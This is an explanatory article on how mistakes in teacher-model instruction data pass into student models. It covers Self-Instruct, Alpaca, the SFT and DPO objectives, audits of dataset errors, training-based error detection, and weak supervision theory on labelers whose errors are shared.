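# How errors in model-generated instruction data carry over into aligned models

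## How models write instruction data and how assistants are trained on it

A large language model trained only on general text continues text well but follows requests poorly. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on instruction data, which pairs instructions (such as "Summarize this letter in two sentences") with answers. Having people write these pairs is slow and expensive, so developers now commonly have another language model write the answers. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

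A student model trained on a teacher model's answers, some of which are wrong, might learn the teacher's manner of answering without its mistakes, or it might repeat the mistakes too. Inherited errors are mistakes that the student makes because its training answers contained them. Whether they occur depends in large part on how the data is produced and what the training formulas reward.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

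Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, worked out the procedure behind much of the early model-written data. They wanted a model to produce its own instruction data from a handful of human examples, and they used GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, in its plain version without any training in following instructions. The steps are these:

1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. These form the starting pool.
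2. The model reads eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and writes new ones in the same vein.
3. For each new instruction, the model labels the task as classification (a choice among a few fixed labels) or not.
4. The model writes an input, where the task needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks the order is reversed: first the possible labels, then an input to fit each. Without this reversal GPT-3 produced lopsided data. For a task on detecting grammar errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences.
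5. A filter admits a new instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing one stays below a threshold (0.7 on a measure called ROUGE-L). Other rules drop instructions about images, duplicates, answers that merely repeat the input, and inputs that appear with two different answers.
6. After many rounds of this, the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

The rounds produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, about one point below the score of an OpenAI model trained on human annotations.

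The filters select for variety and form, and none of them tests whether an answer is true. Only 58% of the answers in a checked sample were acceptable, yet the model improved greatly. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct. That seems plausible for a model that could barely stay on topic before, but it doesn't explain what the model learned from the wrong content. Self-Instruct is also a mild case because the teacher and student are the same model, GPT-3, which would presumably have given many of the wrong answers anyway.

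*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early descendant, used one model to write the data and trained another on it. It started from the same 175 seed tasks but used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on this data cost under $100 more. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, the fine-tuned model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The fine-tuned model had also picked up text-davinci-003's style, including its rather short answers.

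Alpaca also made mistakes, such as giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974. This example doesn't establish that Alpaca inherited the error from its teacher, text-davinci-003, because the error could already have been in LLaMA before training on the teacher's answers. Taori and colleagues attributed Alpaca's limitations to both the underlying model and the instruction data. They also noticed that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 did, so some of its mistakes were probably not copied. Showing that an error was inherited requires finding it in the training answers or, better, changing those answers and checking whether the student's output changes.

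### Who writes the data now

Training assistants on model-written instruction data, the practice that Self-Instruct and Alpaca started, has become routine. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe it as widely adopted in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, and the public datasets they compare with their own all have answers from language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

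The most exact figures come from Olmo 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of the 2.27 million examples used to train the smaller of the family's two reasoning models. Adding up the listed sources shows that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote about 78% of the answers, and DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote another 12%. Nearly all the rest comes from two existing datasets. People wrote many of the prompts in real conversations with chatbots. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning, the team replaced old answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1.

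Ettinger and colleagues check their data far more than Self-Instruct did. They run code against test cases, though GPT-4.1 wrote those, and use small programs to check that answers follow formatting instructions. For ordinary chat, the filters screen for truncated, repetitive or unsafe text, but a false statement of fact can pass them all. Another filter removes answers that mention other AI developers. The team notes that a model trained on other models' answers needs a fair amount of this filtering to identify itself correctly, which is a small sign that student models copy their teachers' descriptions of themselves.

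Later recipes also train on model-written data, often from the same datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set drawn mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, and Olmo 3 takes some of its code examples from the same family. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using another Nemotron collection, much of it written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. A recurring fault in one teacher can therefore reach several unrelated students through a single popular dataset. Learning from a teacher can also begin before instruction tuning. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained both models for a trillion tokens with guidance from a larger model while they were still base models.

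### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the step in which the student trains on instruction data. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, write in its plain form as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer. $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token of the teacher's answer, given the instruction and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

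So SFT trains the student to give the teacher's exact words a high probability. The loss is calculated the same way whether $y$ came from an expert or from a model that was guessing, and it does not measure whether $y$ is true. When a model writes the answer, Lambert and Luccioni describe its output as a hard label, with no allowance for doubt. Some versions of the loss, such as the one in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025), divide the sum by the length of the answer so that long answers do not dominate. With or without this division, a false date that takes up one token of a 300-token answer has the same weight as each of the other 299 tokens.

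The loss usually covers everything the teacher wrote. In *AutoMaster* (2026), the teacher is a DeepSeek model that carries out tasks with tools, and the loss covers its reasoning and tool calls as well as its final responses. The student therefore learns to reproduce a bad step even when the final result is good, unless someone removes that step from the data.

Even when the training loss is the same, a student's performance depends heavily on which answers it trains on, and a teacher's own test score poorly predicts how much its student will gain. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on one benchmark, and the strongest teacher, which scored 27.0, produced the lowest-scoring student. Style carried over more reliably, as the students' reasoning was about as long as their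 teachers'.

### Preferences, the reference model and β

SFT trains the student to imitate one answer per instruction, while preference fine-tuning uses judgments of which of two answers is better. Preference fine-tuning usually follows SFT, though recipes differ. Among the open models listed in *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, OLMo 2 is trained with SFT, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 has a round of reinforcement learning before the preference pairs.

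The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people choose the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices with a numerical score $r(x,y)$. Finally they let the language model write fresh answers and adjust it to maximize

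$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. In the second, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ in the answers they give, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on, so without the penalty the language model can drift to odd answers that score well for no good reason. But the penalty also keeps the model close to the SFT model, including any errors the SFT model has inherited.

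Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best model for any given reward has a known form, so that one can write the reward in terms of the model itself and train on the pairs directly. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

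where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithm $s(y)$ is positive if training has made an answer likelier than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. At the start the model equals its reference, both logarithms are zero, and $\sigma$ is one half for every pair. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability against the other, always relative to where the reference model had them. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight.

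To bring $\sigma$ to 0.9 on a pair, the model must raise the odds of the preferred answer over the other by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$ compared with the reference model. That factor is nine at β = 1 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. Such a large factor is plausible because the probability of a whole answer is a product over hundreds of tokens. A higher β therefore lets the model reach the same $\sigma$ with a smaller change from the reference model. Values of β from different recipes are not always comparable, however. Ettinger and colleagues set β to 5 but also divide each logarithm by the length of the answer, which holds the model much less closely to the reference than β = 5 otherwise would.

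Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, including its mistakes, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs that need not contain those mistakes. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model is better, and no person compared them. A development model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5 after further SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers, but rose from 70.3 to 72.9 after DPO on the same answers paired with those from Qwen3 0.6B.

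Models now do most of the judging as well. GPT-4.1 ranked some of the pairs for the other version of Olmo 3. In the reinforcement learning stage, Qwen3 32B scored open-ended chat, while programs checked mathematics and code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a generative reward model, which is a language model that scores responses, among its releases. The divergence penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, is optional. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from their reinforcement learning so that the model could change more freely.

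### Random and systematic error

The lasting harm from a wrong answer depends heavily on whether similar examples contain the same error. Random errors do not depend on the input, so they vary between similar examples, while systematic errors recur on every input of a certain kind.

An invented example illustrates the difference between systematic and random errors. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by four, except that century years must be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Suppose one teacher model ignores the exception. It is wrong on three years in every 400, an error rate of 0.75%. A second teacher knows the full rule but makes random mistakes on 0.75% of years. If each answers 40,000 questions about randomly chosen years, each set will contain about 300 wrong answers, so their overall accuracy will be about the same. On century years, however, the first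 teacher is wrong 75% of the time, while the second is still wrong only 0.75% of the time.

Now let a student train on many questions about the year 1900. If a share $q$ of the answers call it a leap year and the student gives that answer probability $p$, the average SFT loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With the second teacher, $q$ is about 0.0075. A student that reaches this minimum and always gives its likeliest answer will be right about 1900 every time, and so more accurate than its teacher. (If it samples its answers at random instead, it will slip as often as the teacher did.) With the first teacher, $q$ is 1, and the loss keeps falling until the student is certain of the wrong answer. A student that already knew the correct calendar would pay for that knowledge on exactly these examples. More data from the same teacher only makes matters worse.

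Real students seldom get the same question so often and must generalize from similar ones, which probably widens the gap. The rule "divisible by four" fits the first teacher's answers perfectly and is simpler than the correct rule. The second teacher's slips follow no rule, so a student can reproduce them only by memorizing each one. Large models can do that, particularly over repeated passes through the data, so random errors are not necessarily harmless. Many real mistakes fall between systematic and random, as when a teacher gets half the questions of one kind wrong.

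Self-Instruct's rule against inputs with two different answers would catch some of the second teacher's errors, since that teacher sometimes gives different answers about the same year, but none of the first teacher's. A preference judge that used the first teacher's four-year rule would rate the correct answer about 1900 below the incorrect one.

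## What errors the data contains and how well they can be detected

Identifying the mistakes a student model could learn requires reading and judging the training answers. Several teams have done this, on samples of 70 to about 6,000 examples. They define errors differently, so their error rates are hard to compare, but they describe many of the same kinds of error.

### What the early audits found

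For Self-Instruct, one of the researchers reviewed 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example each, and judged 58% of the answers acceptable. The same review found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited their instruction, and 54% of the examples were valid in every field. Since 21% of the inputs were unsuitable and 42% of the answers were wrong, at least half of the wrong answers followed a suitable input. The 58% has a sampling error of about seven points either way, and we don't know how much a second judge would have disagreed.

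Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, repeated this review on data from three small open models, which they had first trained by reinforcement learning to write better examples. An expert checked 100 instructions per model and accepted 58% of the answers by Llama 2 7B, 65% by Llama 2 13B and 64% by Mistral 7B. With samples this small, the differences between the models could be due to chance.

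The largest human audit covers Alpaca. For *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), 17 language professionals, none of them an author, examined about 6,000 Alpaca pairs in 129 person-days. They first set aside 1,088 pairs as unsuitable for revision. In 41.7% of these, the input was invalid; for example, the instruction asks for a title for an article, but the input is just a placeholder for a link. Another 27.7% needed specialist knowledge, and 6.5% depended on images, sound or video. The rest were unsafe, sensitive or too laborious to rewrite. The reviewers revised 2,301 (46.8%) of the remaining 4,900 or so pairs.

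That last figure covers more than false answers, because the reviewers had to bring every pair up to 95 points out of 100 on a scale that also rewards warmth and rich detail. In 43.7% of the revised answers, the main change was to add explanation, background or further angles. Correcting facts or arithmetic was the main change in only 6.7%, which is about 150 answers, or 3% of those examined. The actual share of false answers is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues counted each revision only under its main type, and because the reviewers had already set aside about 300 pairs as beyond their expertise.

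A stronger teacher still makes a fair number of mistakes. For *TaskBench*, a test of how well models plan the use of software tools, GPT-4 wrote both the user requests and the correct plans. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) report that their labeling team found 18 faulty samples in a random 148, about 12%. Some requests were incomplete or impossible to carry out. In other samples, the plan gave a tool the wrong type of input or a wrong value, or linked the tools incorrectly. For example, one request was to find articles on climate change, analyze their sentiment and translate the foreign ones into English. GPT-4's plan sent the translator the results of the sentiment analysis instead of the articles. *TaskBench* is a test set, so student models may not have been trained on these plans, but developers produce training data for tool use in much the same way.

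### How current data compares

Recent pipelines do more checking before training. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025), for example, compares answers with a reference solution or runs them against test cases where these exist, and drops those that fail. Some errors still pass such checks. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model to write solutions to invented programming problems. They ran several solutions to each problem on the same test inputs, took the most common output as correct, and kept the solution that matched best. A human audit of 150 of the resulting supervised fine-tuning tasks found that 90.0% of the problems were well defined and 87.3% of the chosen solutions were correct.

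The voted test outputs were also correct for 87.3% of the tasks, and 94% of the wrong ones had the same cause. Some problems asked for a function but did not specify what the program should read and print. The majority output for these problems was empty, presumably because the solutions defined the function and printed nothing. A majority vote can't correct an error that every solution makes. Wu and colleagues removed this pattern with a simple filter, but someone had to read the data to find it first.

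Data with a narrower scope can contain fewer errors. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a training set of deliberately faulty translations of mathematics into formal language, each labeled with its type of error. Human reviewers judged 196 of 200 labels correct, and most of the disputed labels involved similar types of error.

Where a program or a narrow definition can settle what is correct, a current dataset may have errors in a tenth of its examples or fewer, on tasks much harder than those of 2022. Error rates in open-ended chat are less certain. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) covers about two million examples from two popular datasets, but the judge was another language model. It rated over 80% of the instructions good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor, though these ratings measure how clear the requests are, not whether the answers are true.

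### Six kinds of error

The most careful classification of errors in instruction data is *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of examples labeled as faulty or sound. It draws on Alpaca, Super-Natural Instructions (a large set of language tasks that researchers prepared by hand) and the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, which turns older datasets into instructions.

For Alpaca they took 300 examples that a volunteer clean-up project had changed or dropped, and paired each with the most similar example from the cleaned version. Three of the researchers then judged which of the two was better, without knowing which was which. An example counted as faulty only if all three agreed after discussion. They describe six categories of error:

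| Category | What it covers | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | Wrong, missing or reversed answers, or answers in the wrong form | A passage explains how twins can have different fathers. Asked whether this is possible, the recorded answer is "No" (Super-Natural Instructions). |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | False or outdated facts, wrong sums | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 appears as 6.4. It is 6.8 (Alpaca). |
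| Noise | Stray text in any field | The input to a request for an essay on public transportation reads "No input required" (Alpaca). |
| Underspecified input | Too little information to do the task | The instruction asks for a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand, and the input is only "The article". The answer reports 63 rescued bears (Alpaca). |
| Model-modality mismatch | Tasks that need an image, a table or web access | The input mentions a dataset of 500 people's incomes but contains no data. The answer gives the mean as $50,000 (Alpaca). |
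| Formatting | Lost spaces, corrupted punctuation | An answer contains the string "togotothe tidepool" (Super-Natural Instructions). |

Of the 146 faulty Alpaca examples, 77 are noise and only 14 are errors of fact or arithmetic. These shares partly reflect what the clean-up project looked for, so they are not error rates for Alpaca as a whole.

### Flaws that recur and slips that do not

In both the bears example and the mean income example, the teacher model lacks an input it needs and answers as if it had it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such examples as errors because an assistant ought to ask for the missing input. Of their 146 faulty Alpaca examples, 42 fall into the two categories for missing or unusable input. In the CoachLM audit, roughly 525 pairs, almost 9% of those reviewed, had an invalid input or an unsupported medium. Liu and colleagues kept those pairs in their training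 data so that the comparison between models would be fair.

Newer data still contains unsupported claims. In *StethoLM* (2026), a researcher with clinical training reviewed 70 model-written pairs about heart and lung recordings. The types of fault included sounds that the recording's annotations did not mention and plausible but unsupported clinical interpretations.

This error is systematic in the sense that matters for a student model, because the answer is made up whenever the input is missing, and no contrary examples teach the student to ask for it. The student can therefore learn to write a confident summary when asked to summarize an absent article. It can't learn from such data that rescues in Thailand involve 63 bears, since the made-up details differ every time.

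Arithmetic mistakes are closer to random error. Another Alpaca answer in *DONKII* gives the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67, when it is 12.33. The teacher therefore got at least two averages wrong, one too low and one too high, and no simple wrong rule explains both answers. The teacher may well be unreliable on averages in general, which would make the chance of an error systematic even though the wrong values are not.

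### Finding errors by watching a model train

Reading 6,000 pairs took 129 person-days, so an automatic method would be very useful. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested one that needs no separate judge. It relies on the fact that a model learns some examples more easily than others:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, errors included, for several passes (epochs).
2. In each epoch, record the probability that the model gives to every token of every training answer.
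3. Average these probabilities over the tokens of an answer and then over the epochs.
4. Rank the examples, with the lowest averages first, as the most likely errors.

With $E$ epochs and $T$ tokens in the answer, the error score is

$$\text{score}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{E\,T}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_e(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_e$ is the probability that the model gives to a token of the answer in epoch $e$. The minus sign makes a high score mean a suspicious example. The researchers also tried three alternatives: perplexity (a measure based on the logarithms of the same probabilities), the single least likely token, and the margin between the recorded token and its strongest rival. The plain average did best overall. They trained T5 models, an older family from Google, in four sizes from 60 million to 3 billion parameters.

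The metric is average precision. For each true error in the ranked list, it takes the share of errors among the examples up to and including that one, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of errors in the pool.

The best error-detection result was 55.4% on Alpaca, against 45.1% for chance, and 48.1% on Super-Natural Instructions, against 34.9%. On P3 it was 84.3%, against 50.0%, but the researchers had inserted those errors themselves by blanking out answers, swapping them between examples, replacing them with a weak model's output, or cutting prompts in half. A swapped answer is easy to spot because it doesn't fit the prompt, whereas a teacher model's own mistake usually fits the question and reads well.

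The Alpaca result is weaker than it looks. It is the best of 16 combinations of score and model size, all compared on the same few hundred examples, and several of the others performed near chance. Three people had also agreed that the faulty examples were faulty, so the method did poorly on errors that are fairly plain to a careful reader.

The method's weak results came mostly from noise, where the ranking reached 49.8% against 48.4% for chance. That makes sense if many of these examples resemble the essay on public transportation, where the stray text is in the input and the answer is fine, so the answer's probability doesn't help detect the error. The method reached 55.7% against 29.8% for factual errors and 72.2% against 48.0% for underspecified inputs, but these figures are rough because they rest on only 14 and 13 faulty examples. Still, the result for underspecified inputs fits the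 example about bears, where even a student that has learned to make things up can't predict the number 63.

### Why a consistent error escapes

In the leap-year example, if a share $q$ of the answers about 1900 is wrong, a student that fits the data gives the wrong answer with probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.0075, the wrong answers have that probability and the right ones have 0.9925, so the ranking separates them perfectly. If $q$ is 0.6, the right answers are less likely, so the method flags them as errors. If $q$ is 1, every answer is wrong and has a probability near 1, so the ranking can't single out any of them.

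The score therefore measures how far an example departs from the rest of the data. It reflects factual accuracy only where the model had already learned the relevant facts. A student model that had already learned the calendar would give the wrong answer a low probability at first, until training gradually overwrote what it had learned. This may partly explain why averaging the score over all epochs worked better than using the last epoch alone, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. But a student that starts with the same misconception as its teacher would not give the wrong answer a low probability even at first.

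Scoring examples in groups can detect some errors that individual scores miss. In Super-Natural Instructions, a mistake in preparing a task often introduces errors into a large share of its examples. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues rated whole tasks by the median score of their examples, average precision rose to 69.3%, though only 17 tasks were faulty. A task with perfectly consistent errors would probably still go undetected, since such errors are easy to learn. Alpaca isn't divided into tasks, so someone would first have to group its examples.

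Newer tests of error detection still rely on inserted errors. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks models to repair a tool-use dataset that its makers corrupted in seven ways. *Evian* (2026), which covers instructions about images, uses a language model to write defects that fit the content of each answer. These should be harder to find than random swaps, but they may not resemble the errors a model makes unintentionally.

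*MathDebugger* (2025) comes closer to the real problem, with 2,000 mathematical answers by three models, of which human annotators marked 610 as wrong. The answers were selected deliberately, so this isn't a natural error rate. Even in mathematics, the annotators agreed less about errors when the problems were harder. Their agreement was 0.87 for simple problems and 0.76 for challenging ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

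### Whether the errors reach the trained model

An appendix to *DONKII* reports what it calls a preliminary test of how errors in training data affect the trained model. The researchers trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on the 17 faulty tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and 100 other tasks. About 8% of the 6,985 examples were wrong. They then trained a second copy with those examples corrected. The first model scored 35.7% and the second 35.9% on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. The first model also gave the right answer to some examples for which it had seen a wrong answer in training.

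This is less reassuring than it sounds. The test left out every task that appeared in training, so the small gap shows that the errors did little harm elsewhere, and cannot show whether the model got the faulty tasks themselves wrong. The right answers on faulty examples do bear on that, but the appendix doesn't count them. (Later training may also matter: *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports, for a small model on school mathematics, that accuracy after SFT barely predicts accuracy after reinforcement learning.)

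The other observation in the appendix suggests the opposite. T0 is a published model trained on P3, and one of the P3 templates asks whether two questions have the same meaning. By mistake, every training answer for this template was empty. When the researchers gave T0 the template, it always returned an empty answer. The error appears in both the training data and the output, which is better evidence of inheritance than Alpaca's mistake about the capital of Tanzania. However, the researchers did not retrain T0 with the template repaired.

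The amount of faulty data and the simplicity of the error may help explain the two results, along with the error's consistency. T0's faulty examples all had the same wrong answer, but the errors in the 17 faulty tasks recurred too. The first model was given at most 64 examples of each task, and T0's wrong answer was an empty string, which is about the easiest answer to learn.

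## What weak supervision theory says about labelers with shared errors

Weak supervision means training a model on labels from several cheap, imperfect sources instead of verified labels. A labeler is any source that assigns labels, whether a person, a hand-written rule or a language model. A central problem in the theory is whether labelers' mistakes cancel out or add up, which depends on how the mistakes are related. Most of the theory concerns simple labels such as yes and no, so it fits instruction data only roughly, but it gives exact results on when voting removes errors and when it can't.

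### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The oldest of these methods comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which any observer may be wrong and nobody knows the true answer. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The procedure alternates between guessing the truth and grading the observers:

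1. Guess the true answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each observer's answers with the guesses to estimate how often that observer makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each possible answer is, with more weight on the observers who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

This looks circular, and the simplest case shows why it can still work. Three labelers answer yes-or-no questions. Write yes as +1 and no as −1, let $Y$ be the true answer and $\lambda_i$ the vote of labeler $i$, and define $a_i = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y]$. This is twice the labeler's accuracy minus one, so it is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Suppose each labeler is equally accurate whichever answer is true, and that, given the true answer, one labeler's mistakes are independent of another's.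 Then for any two labelers

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i \lambda_j] = a_i a_j.$$

The left side is how often the two agree minus how often they disagree, which anyone can count without an answer key. Three labelers give three such equations, and Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use the solution

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}.$$

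Suppose the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Labelers 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula gives $a_1 = 0.8$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Two labelers would not be enough, because there would be one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about doctors and recommends three independent observers.

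The agreement rates give only the absolute value of $a_1$. Labelers who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as labelers who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the labelers are usually right or usually wrong. Using the method therefore requires assuming that they do better than chance.

### Data programming and its conditions

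*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to make training sets. Users write short programs called labeling functions, each of which votes on some examples and abstains on the rest. For example, a function might mark a sentence as reporting that a gene causes a disease if a database lists the pair. In the basic model, function $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$ and, when it votes, is right with probability $\alpha_i$. The software looks for the values of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ that make the observed votes most probable, summing over both possible true labels. It then trains a classifier on the resulting label probabilities, so that uncertain labels have less influence than confident ones.

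If the errors are independent, the best way to combine votes is to weight each one by $\log\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}$, where $\alpha_i$ is the labeler's accuracy. A labeler with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2, which outweighs two labelers with 70% accuracy (0.85 each). On three tasks of extracting facts from text, the method scored an average of 2.34 F1 points higher than the older practice of taking the first rule that applied. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

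Ratner and colleagues also prove that the classifier improves with more unlabeled examples at the same rate as it would with more hand-labeled ones. Two of the conditions for this result concern systematic error. The votes must follow the assumed model, which in its basic version means that the labelers' errors are independent. The input must also contain no information about the true label beyond what the votes provide.

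The leap-year teacher, which ignores the exception for century years, violates the condition on inputs. If every labeler votes that a year is a leap year, the vote is probably right, but knowing that the year is 1900 shows that the vote is wrong. A systematic error by definition depends on the kind of input, so the guarantee does not cover it.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors might be independent when predictions come from advisers who have not spoken to each other, or from algorithms built on different principles or different sources of information. Language models trained on much the same text do not clearly fit either description.

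### What a vote is worth

Suppose five labelers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$10\,(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5\,(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942.$$

Now suppose that on a random half of the inputs, all five labelers repeat one answer, perhaps because they look it up in the same place. The majority vote on those inputs is right 80% of the time, the same as a single labeler. On the other half, the labelers err independently and the vote is right 94.2% of the time, as before, so overall accuracy is 87.1%. Adding labelers helps only on the independent half, so overall accuracy can approach 90% but never exceed it. If all five always err on the same inputs, their votes are identical and the majority stays at 80%.

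| Labelers, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | One shared answer half the time | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

Every labeler in the table has the same accuracy, so testing them one at a time would not reveal which column applies.

Shared answers also make a unanimous vote less reliable. With five independent labelers, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. When the labelers share an answer half the time, a unanimous answer is right only 84.9% of the time, while the majority answer in a split vote is right 91.4% of the time. The split vote is more reliable here because it happens only when the labelers answer separately. A developer who kept only the unanimous answers would therefore get less accurate data than one who kept every majority answer.

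Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to express this loss as a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of labelers and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two labelers' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In the half-shared case $\bar\phi$ is 0.5, so five labelers are worth about 1.7 votes and no number of them is worth more than two. (For nine language models judging one set of texts, Kohli gets 2.2.) The formula describes how much averaging steadies the result. It doesn't give the accuracy of the vote, which also depends on which errors the labelers share.

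Weighting the votes more cleverly won't necessarily help. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that, under some patterns of dependence, methods that assume independence keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. In their construction, the judges tend to vote alike when one label is true and separately when the other is. Sometimes they vote alike for the wrong label, and a method that assumes independence counts this as overwhelming evidence for it. The best possible method makes almost no errors in the same situation because it uses the strength of the agreement to infer the true label, whichever way the votes fall, but it has to know the pattern of dependence.

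### How a fitted model comes to favor copies

Dependence between labelers causes larger errors when their accuracies are also estimated from the votes. Suppose three labelers are each 80% accurate, and labeler 2 is an exact copy of labeler 1. The copies always agree, so $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]$ is 1 instead of 0.36, while the other two products remain 0.36. The three-labeler formula then gives $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $a_3 = 0.36$, which correspond to estimated accuracies of 100% for the copies and 68% for the independent labeler. The estimates are wrong because the formula attributes all agreement to accuracy, even when it comes from copying.

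Torrance (1994) found in simulations of medical observers that the method usually underestimated the error rates of dependent observers and overestimated those of independent observers in the same group. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Test Performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derive the estimates for three medical tests and conclude that these estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

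*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example, which is more extreme. In it, five of ten labelers are identical and 50% accurate, so they amount to one coin flip counted five times. The other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the identical five at 100% and that of the other five at 50%.

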